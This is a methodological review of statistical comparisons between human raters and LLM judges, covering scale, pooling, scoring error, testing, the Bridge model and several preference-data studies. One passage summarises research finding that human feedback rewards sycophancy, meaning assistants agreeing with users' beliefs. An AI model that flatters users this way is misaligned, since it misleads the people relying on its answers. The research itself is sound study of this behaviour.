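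*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) introduced sociologists to the problem. It examined the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to associate professor. Each published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a statistically significant difference. This could have meant that departments gave women less credit for their papers, or that unmeasured factors played a larger part in women's careers. Unmeasured factors would shrink all the coefficients for women, and every other coefficient was also smaller for them. Once Allison allowed the amount of noise to differ between the sexes, the difference in the effect of articles was no longer significant.

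The noise includes the effect of any criterion missing from the rubric, so adding an important one can raise all the other weights, possibly by different proportions for the person and the judge.

Comparisons between people and language models can depend heavily on how the analysis treats noise in their choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared the two in gambling tasks. Under a standard model of risky choice, people appeared to be far more risk-averse than the language models and to distort probabilities far more. Under a version with two parameters for decisiveness, people's risk attitudes and treatment of probabilities were similar to those of most language models, and the difference appeared entirely in decisiveness. The two versions fitted the choices about equally well.

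Scale cannot change the sign of a weight, because the amount of noise is always positive. The judge's weight on brevity is negative and the person's is positive, so the two really differ unless sampling error produced the difference in sign.

Whether to remove scale depends on the question. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that concern about scale is usually misplaced, because most researchers care about the observed outcome rather than a hidden quantity behind it. They list choice models in economics among the exceptions, since the researcher may want to study utility itself. A developer who wants to know how an LLM judge's verdicts will differ from people's, whatever the cause, should leave scale in. If one answer is more correct and the other is clearer and briefer, the person picks the more correct one 52.5% of the time and the judge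 81.8%. A developer who wants to know whether the judge has the wrong priorities has to remove scale first. With its weights halved to do this, the judge would pick the more correct answer 67.9% of the time.

Percentages depend on scale, as coefficients do. Sun and colleagues compared people with three LLM judges on 500 pairs by selection rates, the share of pairs in which a rater picks the answer with a given advantage. In the example, the person picks an answer that is better only on correctness 73.1% of the time, and the judge picks it 88.1% of the time. That 15-point gap could come entirely from the person's choices being noisier.

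### Ratios, normalised weights and a fitted scale term

Dividing one weight by another cancels the noise, because s appears in both. Economists do this when they divide a product feature's coefficient by the price coefficient to get a willingness to pay. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) calculates such figures for a language model. Answers have no price, so the analyst has to choose one of the criteria as the unit. In units of correctness, brevity is worth 0.5 to the person and −0.15 to the judge.

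The criterion used as the unit should have a large, well-measured weight. The standard error of a ratio can be approximated with the delta method, which *Personal preference or system role?* (2026) uses for a similar comparison in a survey of electric-car drivers. If each of the person's weights has a standard error of 0.14 and the estimates are uncorrelated, the ratio of brevity to correctness has a standard error of about 0.16. The ratio of correctness to clarity is 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.94, because clarity's weight is small and uncertain. Even an exact match between two raters on that ratio would be weak evidence that they share priorities. Both raters also have to care about the unit equally. If correctness is the unit and the judge cares less about it than the person does, every other criterion will seem to matter more to the judge than it does.

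Another approach is to divide each set of weights by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The person's weights become 0.84, 0.34 and 0.42, and the judge's become 0.92, 0.37 and −0.14. The judge again appears to put slightly more weight on correctness and clarity, this time because its weight on brevity is small in magnitude. Normalising makes a difference on one criterion show up as differences on the others too.

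A correlation between the two sets of weights also ignores scale. Cao and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.609 between judges. When they fitted each judge's weights on separate halves of the data, the reliabilities were at least 0.911, so sampling noise alone does not explain the low correlation. But the Pearson correlation depends on how the researcher names the criteria. In the three-criterion example it is 0.79. If the researcher calls the third criterion length instead of brevity, both raters' weights on it change sign and the correlation rises to 0.94, although the raters have not changed. Cosine similarity is 0.84 under either name because it does not subtract the mean.

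Allison's solution was to estimate the difference in scale. Let G be 1 for the judge's verdicts and 0 for the person's. A single regression on both sets of verdicts then has log-odds of

(1 + δG) × (b + Σ w_i d_i + c G d_brevity)

Allison's version also gives each group its own constant. The factor 1 + δ is the judge's scale relative to the person's, and c is the difference in the brevity weight after rescaling. In the example, δ is 1 and c is −0.65. A program can find δ by trying a range of values and keeping the one that makes the verdicts most probable.

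This works only because the formula gives the two raters equal underlying weights on correctness and clarity. The researcher has to assume that at least one weight is equal and cannot tell from the choices which one it is. If all the judge's underlying weights were twice the other rater's, the researcher would mistake this for a difference in noise, however many verdicts they collected.

Williams gives an example of this ambiguity in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2024). The sociologists Hauser and Andrew had developed a model in which background factors have proportionally smaller effects in some groups than in others. When Williams ran their program on Allison's biochemists, it returned the same coefficients as Allison's method and the same factor for women, 26% below one. Allison interprets this factor as extra noise in women's careers, but in Hauser and Andrew's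 model it means that publications and other qualifications really counted for less. In *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009), Williams had advised against routine use of Allison's method and recommended a broader family of models in which several variables can affect the noise.

Williams's handout also shows that an apparent difference can come from the wrong functional form. The effect of articles on promotion levels off as the number of articles grows. When Williams added a squared term for articles, the difference in this effect between men and women shrank from −0.038 to −0.005, without any adjustment for noise. This risk is smaller when the person and the judge rate the same pairs, because both then see the same range of differences in length or correctness.

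### Pooled human votes

A judge is a single rater, but the human weights in most studies come from many people. Suppose half of the users have a weight of 2 on a criterion and the other half have a weight of 0. In pairs that differ only on this criterion, the better answer wins 88.1% of the votes from the first group and 50% from the second, or 69.0% overall. The pooled weight is ln(0.690/0.310), or about 0.80, which is below the average weight of 1.0 and matches neither group's weight.

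Dividing by another weight doesn't fix this. If everyone has a weight of 1.0 on correctness, pairs that differ only on correctness will give 1.0, while the disputed criterion still gets 0.80. Pooling therefore makes criteria people disagree on look less important than criteria they agree on. If half the users want short answers and the other half want long ones equally strongly, the pooled weight on length is zero. A judge with a modest preference for short answers would then look biased, even though half the users share that preference.

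*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a gap of this kind in fiction. Human readers preferred stories by reasoning models 55.2% of the time, and the LLM judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. In log-odds, these are about 0.2 and 4.1. Individual annotators' preferences varied widely, so the near-even human average may not mean that each reader was nearly indifferent. The judge may still be wrong to favour one kind of story almost every time. A fair test would compare the judge with individual readers as well as with their average.

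With enough votes per person, a researcher can fit separate weights for each person or use a mixed logit model, which estimates how weights are distributed across people. The problem of scale returns in such models. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the argument that much of the variation between consumers is in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others, and offers a model meant to capture variation in both scale and preferences. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose reply that choices identify only the product of scale and preference, so researchers cannot distinguish random variation in one from random variation in the other. They attribute the newer models' better fit to more flexible distributions of weights.

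Pooled weights also depend on who voted. If three quarters of the users have a weight of 2 and the rest have 0, the pooled figure rises from 0.80 to 1.30. Kuha and Mills note more generally that an average effect has a true value only for a particular group of people. A judge that matches the users of one website may not match those of another.

### Errors in the criterion scores

The regression treats the criterion scores as correct, but a scorer can misjudge which answer is more accurate or clearer. Suppose a rater has a weight of 1.10 on correctness, so the more correct answer wins 75.0% of the time. If the scorer reverses 15% of its scores at random, the answer that it marks as more correct wins

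0.85 × 75.0% + 0.15 × 25.0% = 67.5%

of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.73. More data will not bring the estimate back to 1.10.

The same rate of scoring errors shrinks larger weights by a larger proportion. The person's correctness weight falls from 1.0 to 0.67 and the judge's from 2.0 to 1.19, so the judge's weight appears to be 1.8 times the person's instead of twice as large. Some criteria are also harder to score than others. A program can count words almost perfectly, but checking correctness may require expertise. If only the correctness scores contain errors, the person's brevity weight of 0.5 appears to be 75% of the correctness weight instead of 50%. Both raters will then seem to care more about superficial qualities, relative to correctness, than they do.

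A more serious problem arises when the scorer and the judge are related models. Suppose a person and a judge both have a weight of 1.10 on correctness as they perceive it. The person perceives it accurately, but the judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the scorer. The regression then estimates a weight of 1.10 for the judge and 0.73 for the person, so the judge appears to value correctness 50% more. With accurate scores the result would be reversed, because the judge's mistakes would lower its estimated weight. Assuming that the judge and scorer share every mistake is extreme, but sharing some of them distorts the comparison in the same direction. Mittal and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.1 as the scorer, and their 13 judges included GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

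*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes the same danger in scientific research that uses language models to label data. Models make different errors, so regression results can depend on which model supplied the labels. In the paper's example, a medical study uses a model to detect an adverse event from records. The estimates are reliable only if the model's error rate is unrelated to the treatment and the other variables under study.

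Experts can score a sample of the pairs to estimate the scorer's error rate. If the scorer reverses a share e of its scores at random, and the answer it marks as better wins a share p of the time, the corrected share is (p − e)/(1 − 2e). This recovers the 75.0% in the first example. The correction assumes that the scorer's errors are unrelated to the verdicts, so it does not help when the judge makes the same errors. In that case, the expert scores should replace the scorer's, at least for the sample. Repeating the analysis with a scorer from another developer costs less than using experts, but models from different developers may make some of the same mistakes.

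### Testing a difference

Both sets of weights are estimates, so a test of their difference has to include the uncertainty in both. The usual statistic is

z = (w_J − w_H) / √(SE_J² + SE_H² − 2C)

where J and H stand for the judge and the human, and C is the covariance between the two estimates. If both standard errors are 0.14 and C is zero, the difference has a standard error of 0.20. Some studies, including that of Mittal and colleagues in its comparison of individual judges, instead check whether the judge's interval excludes the human point estimate. With two equally uncertain estimates, that check reports a false difference about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

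The covariance matters because the two raters usually see the same pairs. If a few of the longer answers happen to contain an excellent example that nobody scored, both raters may favour them, and both brevity weights will be too low. This shared error partly cancels when one weight is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.20 to 0.14. A bootstrap accounts for the covariance if it resamples pairs, keeping both raters' verdicts on each pair together, then refits both models and records the difference in each round. Resampling the two sets of verdicts separately would ignore the covariance.

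The resampling also has to keep grouped responses together, and the groups can differ between people and models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared people and models on short descriptions with varied attributes. It clustered the human standard errors by respondent, because most people rated eight descriptions each, and each model's standard errors by description, because there were 200 responses to each description.

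Comparing 13 judges with people on 20 criteria takes 260 tests. If no judge differed from people, about 13 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported differences, no matter how the tests depend on one another. Because it allows for any form of dependence, it is about six times as strict as the more common Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when there are 260 tests.

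Judges that see the same items do not provide independent evidence. Averaging the weights of 13 independent judges would reduce a standard error of 0.14 to 0.04, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls only to 0.10. Every judge is also compared with the same human weight. If chance makes that weight too high, all 13 judges will seem to undervalue the criterion, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation. A bootstrap that resamples the same pairs for people and judges together accounts for both problems.

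None of these tests removes the effect of scale. With 200 informative pairs, the difference of 1.0 between the judge's and the person's weights on correctness has a standard error of roughly 0.27, so it is highly significant. But it could still arise entirely because one of them makes noisier choices than the other.

### Bridge

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical model called Bridge that estimates scale and specific deviations together. It does not fit separate weights for people and judges. Instead, it assumes that each pair has a hidden human score, Z_h, which is higher the more people prefer answer B. Two cutoffs, α_1 and α_2, play the part of the threshold in Rao and Kupper's model of ties:

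P(A wins) = σ(α_1 − Z_h)

P(B wins) = 1 − σ(α_2 − Z_h)

The remainder is the chance of a tie. The judge has its own cutoffs and its own score, Z_l, which is a rescaled human score plus deviations that depend on features of the answers:

Z_l = β Z_h + Σ γ_j X_j

Here X_j is the difference between the answers on feature j, such as length, β is the scale factor, and γ_j measures how much more the judge favours the feature than people do. In the running example, β is 2, the γ for brevity is −1.3 and the other two γs are zero. Dividing −1.3 by β gives −0.65, the same difference on the person's scale as before.

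Nobody observes Z_h, so the fitting works backwards from the judge:

1. The researcher obtains the judge's probability for each verdict, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling its verdict 50 times.
2. These probabilities are converted into Z_l. With only two possible verdicts, Z_l is simply the log-odds.
3. An ordered logistic regression predicts the human verdicts from Z_l and the features. If the coefficient on Z_l is a and the coefficient on a feature is c, then β = 1/a and γ = −c/a.

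As the third step shows, the scale can be estimated only if the judge's score varies for reasons other than the listed features and people respond to some of those reasons. If the score were an exact weighted sum of the features, the regression could not separate its effect from theirs, and β would have no unique value. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states a similar condition for a related model: the human score differences must not be reducible to the feature-dependent biases. Bridge therefore also needs an anchor, which is the assumption that, apart from the listed features, the judge's score is a rescaled version of the human score. Bridge also gives each pair a single human score, so it describes people's pooled preferences and not those of individuals.

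Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges, all now old models, on 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench that people had graded on five levels and 5,000 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena that users had voted on. They started with 47 features, including word count, formatting and model-scored qualities such as creativity, then merged those that were strongly correlated. For GPT-4.1 on BigGen Bench, 12 features were significant at the 5% level before the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, but only text length was significant afterwards.

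On Chatbot Arena, three features showed significant gaps for all six judges. Negative numbers mean people favour the feature more than the judge does. The last column, which is not in the original paper, divides the first column by the second.

| Judge | Text length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text | Length ÷ creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
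| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

The result for length is compatible with the common finding that LLM judges favour long answers, because γ is relative to people. A judge can favour long answers but do so less than Chatbot Arena users, and penalising length in the judge's scores would then widen the gap. Maia Polo and colleagues use this argument to support measuring bias relative to human preferences instead of relative to zero.

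The prompts may account for part of the gap. The three open judges on Chatbot Arena (Llama, Selene and Prometheus) received instructions to consider whether answers were concise and, where needed, creative. The three GPT judges received a shorter prompt without these instructions, but they also favoured length less than people did, so the instruction about conciseness cannot be the whole explanation.

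The size of the gaps varies almost fourfold between judges, but the ratio of length to creativity barely changes. We would expect this if the judges differed mainly in β, since each γ is on the judge's own scale. The table therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4.1-nano has four times the length bias of GPT-4.1. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the similar profiles come from similar training. The shared human votes are another possible reason. If the judges' scores predict those votes only weakly, the leftover human preference for long and creative answers will be much the same in the regression for every judge.

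The paper's checks of the method vary in strength. In one, the researchers subtracted a formatting feature from a judge's hidden scores and found that the matching γ fell by exactly 1. This result was guaranteed, because the regression can undo the subtraction exactly. In a more realistic check, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers with headers. The γ for headers moved from −0.36 to −1.01, but the γ for lists moved much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. The judge may have taken the instruction as a general objection to formatting, or the regression may have assigned the effect to the wrong feature. In a third check, the researchers simulated a judge with nonlinear deviations and found that the estimate of scale, β, was much more fragile than the estimates of the deviations, γ. At a moderate level of distortion, the average error in γ was only 0.01, but the error in β was 0.96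 when its true value was 1.

Most of the improvement in predicting human verdicts came from a version that uses no features and adjusts only the judge's scale and cutoffs. The researchers fitted this version with 20 to 320 human labels, and it improved on the judges' raw probabilities on both datasets. Adding the features brought smaller gains. A correction that uses features may also fail on a new model whose answers differ from those in the original data. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* requires that the earlier comparisons determine the judge's biases across the range of features in the new model's answers.

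## Regressions on recorded choices with criteria fixed in advance

The simplest recorded-choice studies start from a list of criteria that the researchers wrote before fitting a model. Two early examples from 2023 used only human ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) tested whether human feedback rewards sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. A model fitted to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about as many as a large neural network trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with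 the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features in every version of the analysis, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some.

The prior in this study was ten times narrower than the one Li and colleagues later used. With 15,000 pairs, it lowers a feature's weight by about 0.05 if the feature differs in half of the pairs, and by about 0.27 if it differs in a tenth of them, which is enough to erase a true effect of six points. The ranking therefore favours features that differ often.

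*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied ratings instead of choices. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5, another group marked ten types of error in them, and a linear regression related the ratings to the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

Factuality may get a low weight partly because people often miss factual errors. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable scores shrink the estimated weight. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, then checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors when the text was assertive. Factuality can therefore get a low weight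 because a confident tone hid the errors, even if readers would have minded them.

### People and 32 models on the same chat answers

Li and colleagues made the first broad comparison of people with language models. They sampled 5,240 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Of these pairs, 400 involved unsafe requests, and the rest fell into ten scenarios, such as code, advice and creative writing. They had 32 language models judge the same pairs, then fitted a separate Bayesian logistic model for each rater and scenario, treating all the human voters as one rater.

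Of the 29 properties, 21 are general qualities such as clarity and politeness. Five apply only to some questions, such as whether an answer corrects a mistake in the question, and three count minor, moderate and severe errors. A program counted words, and GPT-4-Turbo scored everything else. To find errors, it used its own answer to the question as a reference.

Four of the authors checked the scores on 50 pairs. They accepted 93.1% of the general ratings and 160 of the 188 errors that GPT-4-Turbo had listed, but accepted the whole list of errors for only 75 of the 100 answers. They saw each score before deciding whether they agreed with it, which probably made them more lenient than if they had scored the answers independently.

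The table gives the chance that an answer with fewer errors wins when the two answers are otherwise level, averaged over scenarios.

| Advantage | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.86% | 76.19% | 65.27% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.45% | 58.00% | 55.67% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.01% | 50.11% | 50.54% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo is.

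### Does the severe-error gap hold up?

Some of the gap may come from the overall scale of the weights. In log-odds, the weights on severe errors are about 0.53 for people and 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo also tends to have larger weights than people on the other properties it favours, and the regressions predict 87% of its verdicts but 78% of people's. Either noisier human choices or pooling users who want different things would produce all of these differences.

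The order of the properties within each rater is a better guide, because scale doesn't affect it. Avoiding severe errors ranks first or second for GPT-4-Turbo in all ten scenarios and for unsafe requests. For people, it ranks in the top three in eight of these eleven groups. The exceptions are advice, functional writing (such as emails) and, surprisingly, code. For code, people's top three are novelty, rich information and length. Avoiding severe errors does seem to rank higher for GPT-4-Turbo than for people, at least when GPT-4-Turbo is also used to identify those errors.

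The results for the other models also suggest that scale is not the whole explanation, since a rater can be predictable without giving errors much weight. The regressions predict 84% of the verdicts of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen-72B-Chat, nearly as many as for GPT-4-Turbo, but neither model's figure for severe errors is above 65.27%.

GPT-4-Turbo's double role as scorer and judge is harder to dismiss, because a judge that shares the scorer's mistakes can look more attentive to errors than people are. Random scoring mistakes alone could hide a true human figure of 76.19% only if GPT-4-Turbo had reversed roughly a quarter of its severe-error comparisons. The paper's check, though lenient, suggests that it was more accurate than that.

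Cao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a judge's estimated weight rises when the regression uses the judge's own scores. Their judges' average weight on final-answer correctness was 4.29 with each judge's own readings of the answers and 3.26 with a common reading based on the majority. If GPT-4-Turbo's weight on severe errors fell by the same proportion, its figure would drop from 76% to about 71%, still well above the human figure. Scale and scoring mistakes together could still account for much of the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and humans, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

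### Length, admitted limits and agreement with the user

Length is among the top three properties for people in four of the eleven groups (advice, communication, code and knowledge questions) and for GPT-4-Turbo in none. Maia Polo and colleagues reached a similar result with a different Chatbot Arena sample and a model that includes scale. Besides their six main judges, they checked GPT-4-Turbo, which also favoured length less than people did. The gaps between people and judges were not significant on technical questions alone, though the smaller sample made gaps harder to detect. Both studies describe Chatbot Arena users, so the result may not hold for other readers.

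People also disliked answers that admit a limit or a mistake, for example by saying that the assistant can't access the internet. This property is among people's bottom three in nine of the eleven groups, and among GPT-4-Turbo's bottom three in two. The dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests and in the communication scenario, which covers chitchat and value judgements.

The weight on admitted limits may mostly reflect annoyance at not getting help, rather than a dislike of honesty. An answer that says it can't do something usually doesn't do it, and the list has no property for whether the user got what they asked for. The nearest one, relevance, counts as a difference only if one of the answers is completely irrelevant. Refusals also greatly lowered the ratings of Hosking and colleagues, which suggests the same explanation.

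Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, separated ethical refusals, which cite safety or norms, from technical ones, which cite a limit of the system. LLM judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but there was no such gap for technical refusals. A criterion that combines the two would hide this difference.

Harmlessness ranks surprisingly low, in the bottom three in five of the eleven groups, for both people and GPT-4-Turbo. This probably reflects the data more than anyone's values, because the average answer scored 2.90 out of 3 for harmlessness and few pairs can have differed much on it. Suppose a property differs in only 40 of a scenario's 400 pairs, and the answer that scores higher on it wins 30 of those. The raw win rate is 75%, but the prior that Li and colleagues used would lower the estimate to about 55%.

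On questions where the user expressed an opinion, people's most preferred property was support for that opinion, which was not in GPT-4-Turbo's top three. On questions that contained a mistake or bias, GPT-4-Turbo's most preferred property was correcting it, which was not in people's top three. There were only about 400 questions of each kind.

More recent work suggests that the human preference for agreement is modest and depends on the dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. When two answers differed in agreement, people chose the one that agreed more with the user 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, but only 52% of the time in a third dataset, which had annotators from five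 countries.

Whether the claim is valid also matters. The next table shows the percentage of choices that favored the more agreeable answer minus the percentage that favored the less agreeable one.

| Claim in the question | Sharma and colleagues' dataset | Chatbot Arena | Five-country dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

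These figures do not adjust for the answers' other qualities, so they are not weights, but they show why a single criterion such as "agrees with the user" is hard to interpret. An answer can meet it by confirming something true or by endorsing something false, and people choose differently in the two cases.

### Similarity by model size

Li and colleagues also compared the models by correlating their 29 weights in each scenario and averaging the results. The average correlation was 0.83 among models with up to 14 billion parameters and 0.88 among those with more than 30 billion, but 0.74 between the two groups. Whether two models came from the same family made almost no difference.

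A correlation ignores scale, so the larger models' greater decisiveness can't explain this pattern, but their ability to notice things might. If small models miss the errors that GPT-4-Turbo finds, they will all have low weights on errors and resemble one another, whatever their priorities. The regression can't separate the two explanations because it uses GPT-4-Turbo's scores for every model.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant changed the weights it gave the criteria very little. In nine of ten cases, the correlation between a base model's weights and those of its fine-tuned versions was between 0.84 and 0.96. The exception was LLaMA-2-7B, whose verdicts the regression could barely predict. Fine-tuning made the models more decisive. For Mistral-7B, for example, the average difference between the log-probabilities of answering "A" and "B" rose from 0.92 to 5.46. This had little effect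 on the weights because the regressions used only the more probable letter. All 32 models are about three years old, so these findings may not apply to current judges.

### Counting features instead of scoring them

Researchers can avoid a biased scorer by using only features that a computer can count. Sun and colleagues did this on DSArena, a website where users upload a dataset and a question, then vote between two complete analyses. Their main regression includes nine counted features, a constant for position and a strength for each of the 12 competing models.

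They also had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro judge 500 of the pairs. Each judge agreed with the human vote on 66% to 67% of pairs. For each feature, the table gives the odds ratio per standard deviation for people's choices, from a regression that includes all nine features. It then gives how often people and judges picked the report with more of that feature in the 500 pairs, excluding pairs that tied on it.

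| Feature | Odds ratio, all 2,038 votes | People's selection rate | Judges' average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
| More pages | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| More words | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) | – | – | +2.9 |
| More tables | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) | – | – | +1.6 |
| Longer run time | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) | 62.6% | 68.9% | −6.3 |
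| More files | 1.24 (1.01–1.57) | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 1.08 (0.74–1.55) | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

The regression also included model turns and tokens, and both had odds ratios close to 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to visual presentation, while the judges give more weight to tool use and statistical support.

### Why a gap in selection rates is not a difference in weights

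The odds ratios come from a regression on human votes, but nobody fitted a regression to the judges' verdicts. The gaps compare raw selection rates, which combine each feature's own effect with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it.

Pages show the problem. People picked the report with more pages much more often than the judges did, yet the odds ratio gives no sign that people like extra pages once the other features are equal. Suppose that neither people nor judges care about pages, and that people pick the report with more figures 70% of the time and judges 57%. If the report with more figures is also the one with more pages in 85% of pairs, people will pick the one with more pages

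0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 30% = 64%

of the time, and the judges about 55%. A nine-point gap on pages appears even though both weights are zero.

Differences in noise can also create gaps, but they probably don't explain this whole pattern, because the table has sizeable gaps in both directions. If people were merely noisier than the judges, all their selection rates would be closer to 50% and every gap would be negative, or positive if the judges were the noisier group.

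The sample is a more serious concern. Across all 2,038 votes, people picked the report with more figures 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time. In the sample of 500 pairs, these rates were 69.7% and 68.9%. A random sample of that size should rarely differ from the full data by more than four or five points, and Sun and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If people had picked at the same rates in the sample as across all votes, the gap between people and the judges on figures would almost disappear, and the judges would favour pages more than people do. The judges might also choose differently on the full data, but the two largest gaps most need checking.

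More direct evidence on trade-offs comes from 37 pairs in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People picked the more correct report in 15 of these pairs, while the judges picked it in 25 to 29. However, the judges also decided which report was more correct, so this comparison has the same weakness that GPT-4-Turbo's double role created. With only 37 pairs, the rate at which people pick the more correct report could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 57%.

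### The same regression for people and judges

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) fits regressions to the verdicts of people and four LLM judges on the same pairs. Its larger dataset has 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, with votes from 102 researchers. The features include the number of citations, how evenly an answer spreads them over different sources (citation diversity), the answer's length and how much of its content is missing from the other answer. The regressions let effects vary with the question and the models that wrote the answers.

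An increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. The judges seem to weight diversity three or four times as heavily, but some of this difference could come from scale, meaning how consistently they choose. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points with people and by 12.8 with the judge Skywork. Skywork's effects for diversity (+7.0) and number (−12.8) are both a little under four times the human ones, so it may trade diversity against number much as people do but choose more consistently. Consistency alone can't explain the Llama judge's effects of +7.5 and −2.1, because its diversity effect is about four times the human one while its number effect is smaller than the human one.

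The results for length depended on the dataset. In the larger one, people had no clear preference about length, while the Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer answers. In a second dataset of 169 pairs, people were 21.4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer if it was one standard deviation longer, about twice the largest effect for any judge. But every pair compared the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression did not control for which one wrote each answer. If one model tends to write longer answers and people like its answers for another reason, the regression will attribute that preference to length.

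### What counted features gain and miss

Counting features with a program has two advantages over having a model score them. The program doesn't tend to miss the same things as a language-model judge, so its counts of figures or citations can't make the judge look more attentive than people, as GPT-4-Turbo's scores might have. Other researchers can also reproduce the counts exactly, whereas using a different scoring model may change every score.

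Counts, however, leave out much of what readers care about. DSArena users gave accuracy as a reason in 48.5% of the votes with a recorded reason, but none of the nine features measures it. A misleading chart counts as much as a good one, and a two-by-two grid of plots counts as four figures. Run time has one of the larger odds ratios, but people presumably don't like waiting, so it is probably a proxy for thoroughness, which was not measured.

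The citation study has a similar limitation. Its features describe how many sources an answer cites and how varied they are, but not whether those sources support the answer. The researchers who voted could open the sources and check, while the judges saw only the text. Some of the differences between the researchers and the judges may therefore come from information the judges didn't have.

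## Regressions on recorded choices with criteria drawn from the data

A regression can weight only the criteria on its list, and researchers who write the list in advance may omit something that raters respond to. The risk is greatest when researchers know little about what people look for, as when a developer chooses between two suggested lines of code. Several groups have therefore had a language model or an algorithm read the pairs of answers and propose the criteria. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, argue that human feedback contains many idiosyncrasies that researchers may not expect. In one dataset, they found that people strongly avoided answers that mentioned environmental sustainability.

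Two earlier methods, both from 2025, use a language model to draw criteria from the data. VibeCheck, by Dunlap and colleagues, gives the model small batches of answer pairs and asks how the answers differ. It then uses a second prompt to merge recurring differences into a short list, and a model scores every pair on each item. Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, asks a language model for principles that could explain people's choices on individual pairs from a preference dataset, then clusters and ranks the proposals to produce a final list.

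### Testing criteria on the pairs that suggested them

If researchers use the same verdicts to select criteria and to estimate their weights, the regression will exaggerate the weights. Suppose a model proposes 100 criteria that have no effect on anyone's choices, and each differs in 200 pairs. The estimated weights will scatter around zero with a standard error of about 0.14. If a researcher keeps the ten largest in absolute value, their average size will be about 0.29, which corresponds to the favored response winning 57% of the time, and about half of them will be significant at the 5% level. If the researcher estimated these weights again on new pairs, they would average about zero.

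Cross-validating the regression doesn't solve this problem if the researcher chose the criteria after seeing all the verdicts, because every held-out pair has already influenced the list. It is safer to propose criteria from the answers alone, without the verdicts, or to discover the criteria on one set of pairs and estimate their weights on another.

### TRACE

Mittal and colleagues call their method TRACE. The prompt they adapted from VibeCheck shows GPT-4o the answers without the verdicts, so it largely avoids this kind of selection. They applied it in three settings, with about 500 pairs in each:

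- **Code completion.** Copilot Arena, an extension for a code editor, shows a developer two ways to fill in code at the cursor, and the developer accepts one.
- **Code edits.** In EDIT-Bench, a developer highlights some code, describes a change and picks one of two edited versions.
- **Chat.** These pairs are coding questions from Chatbot Arena, where both answers contain code.

The pairs look very different across settings. Two completions typically differ by five lines of code, and two chat answers by 123.

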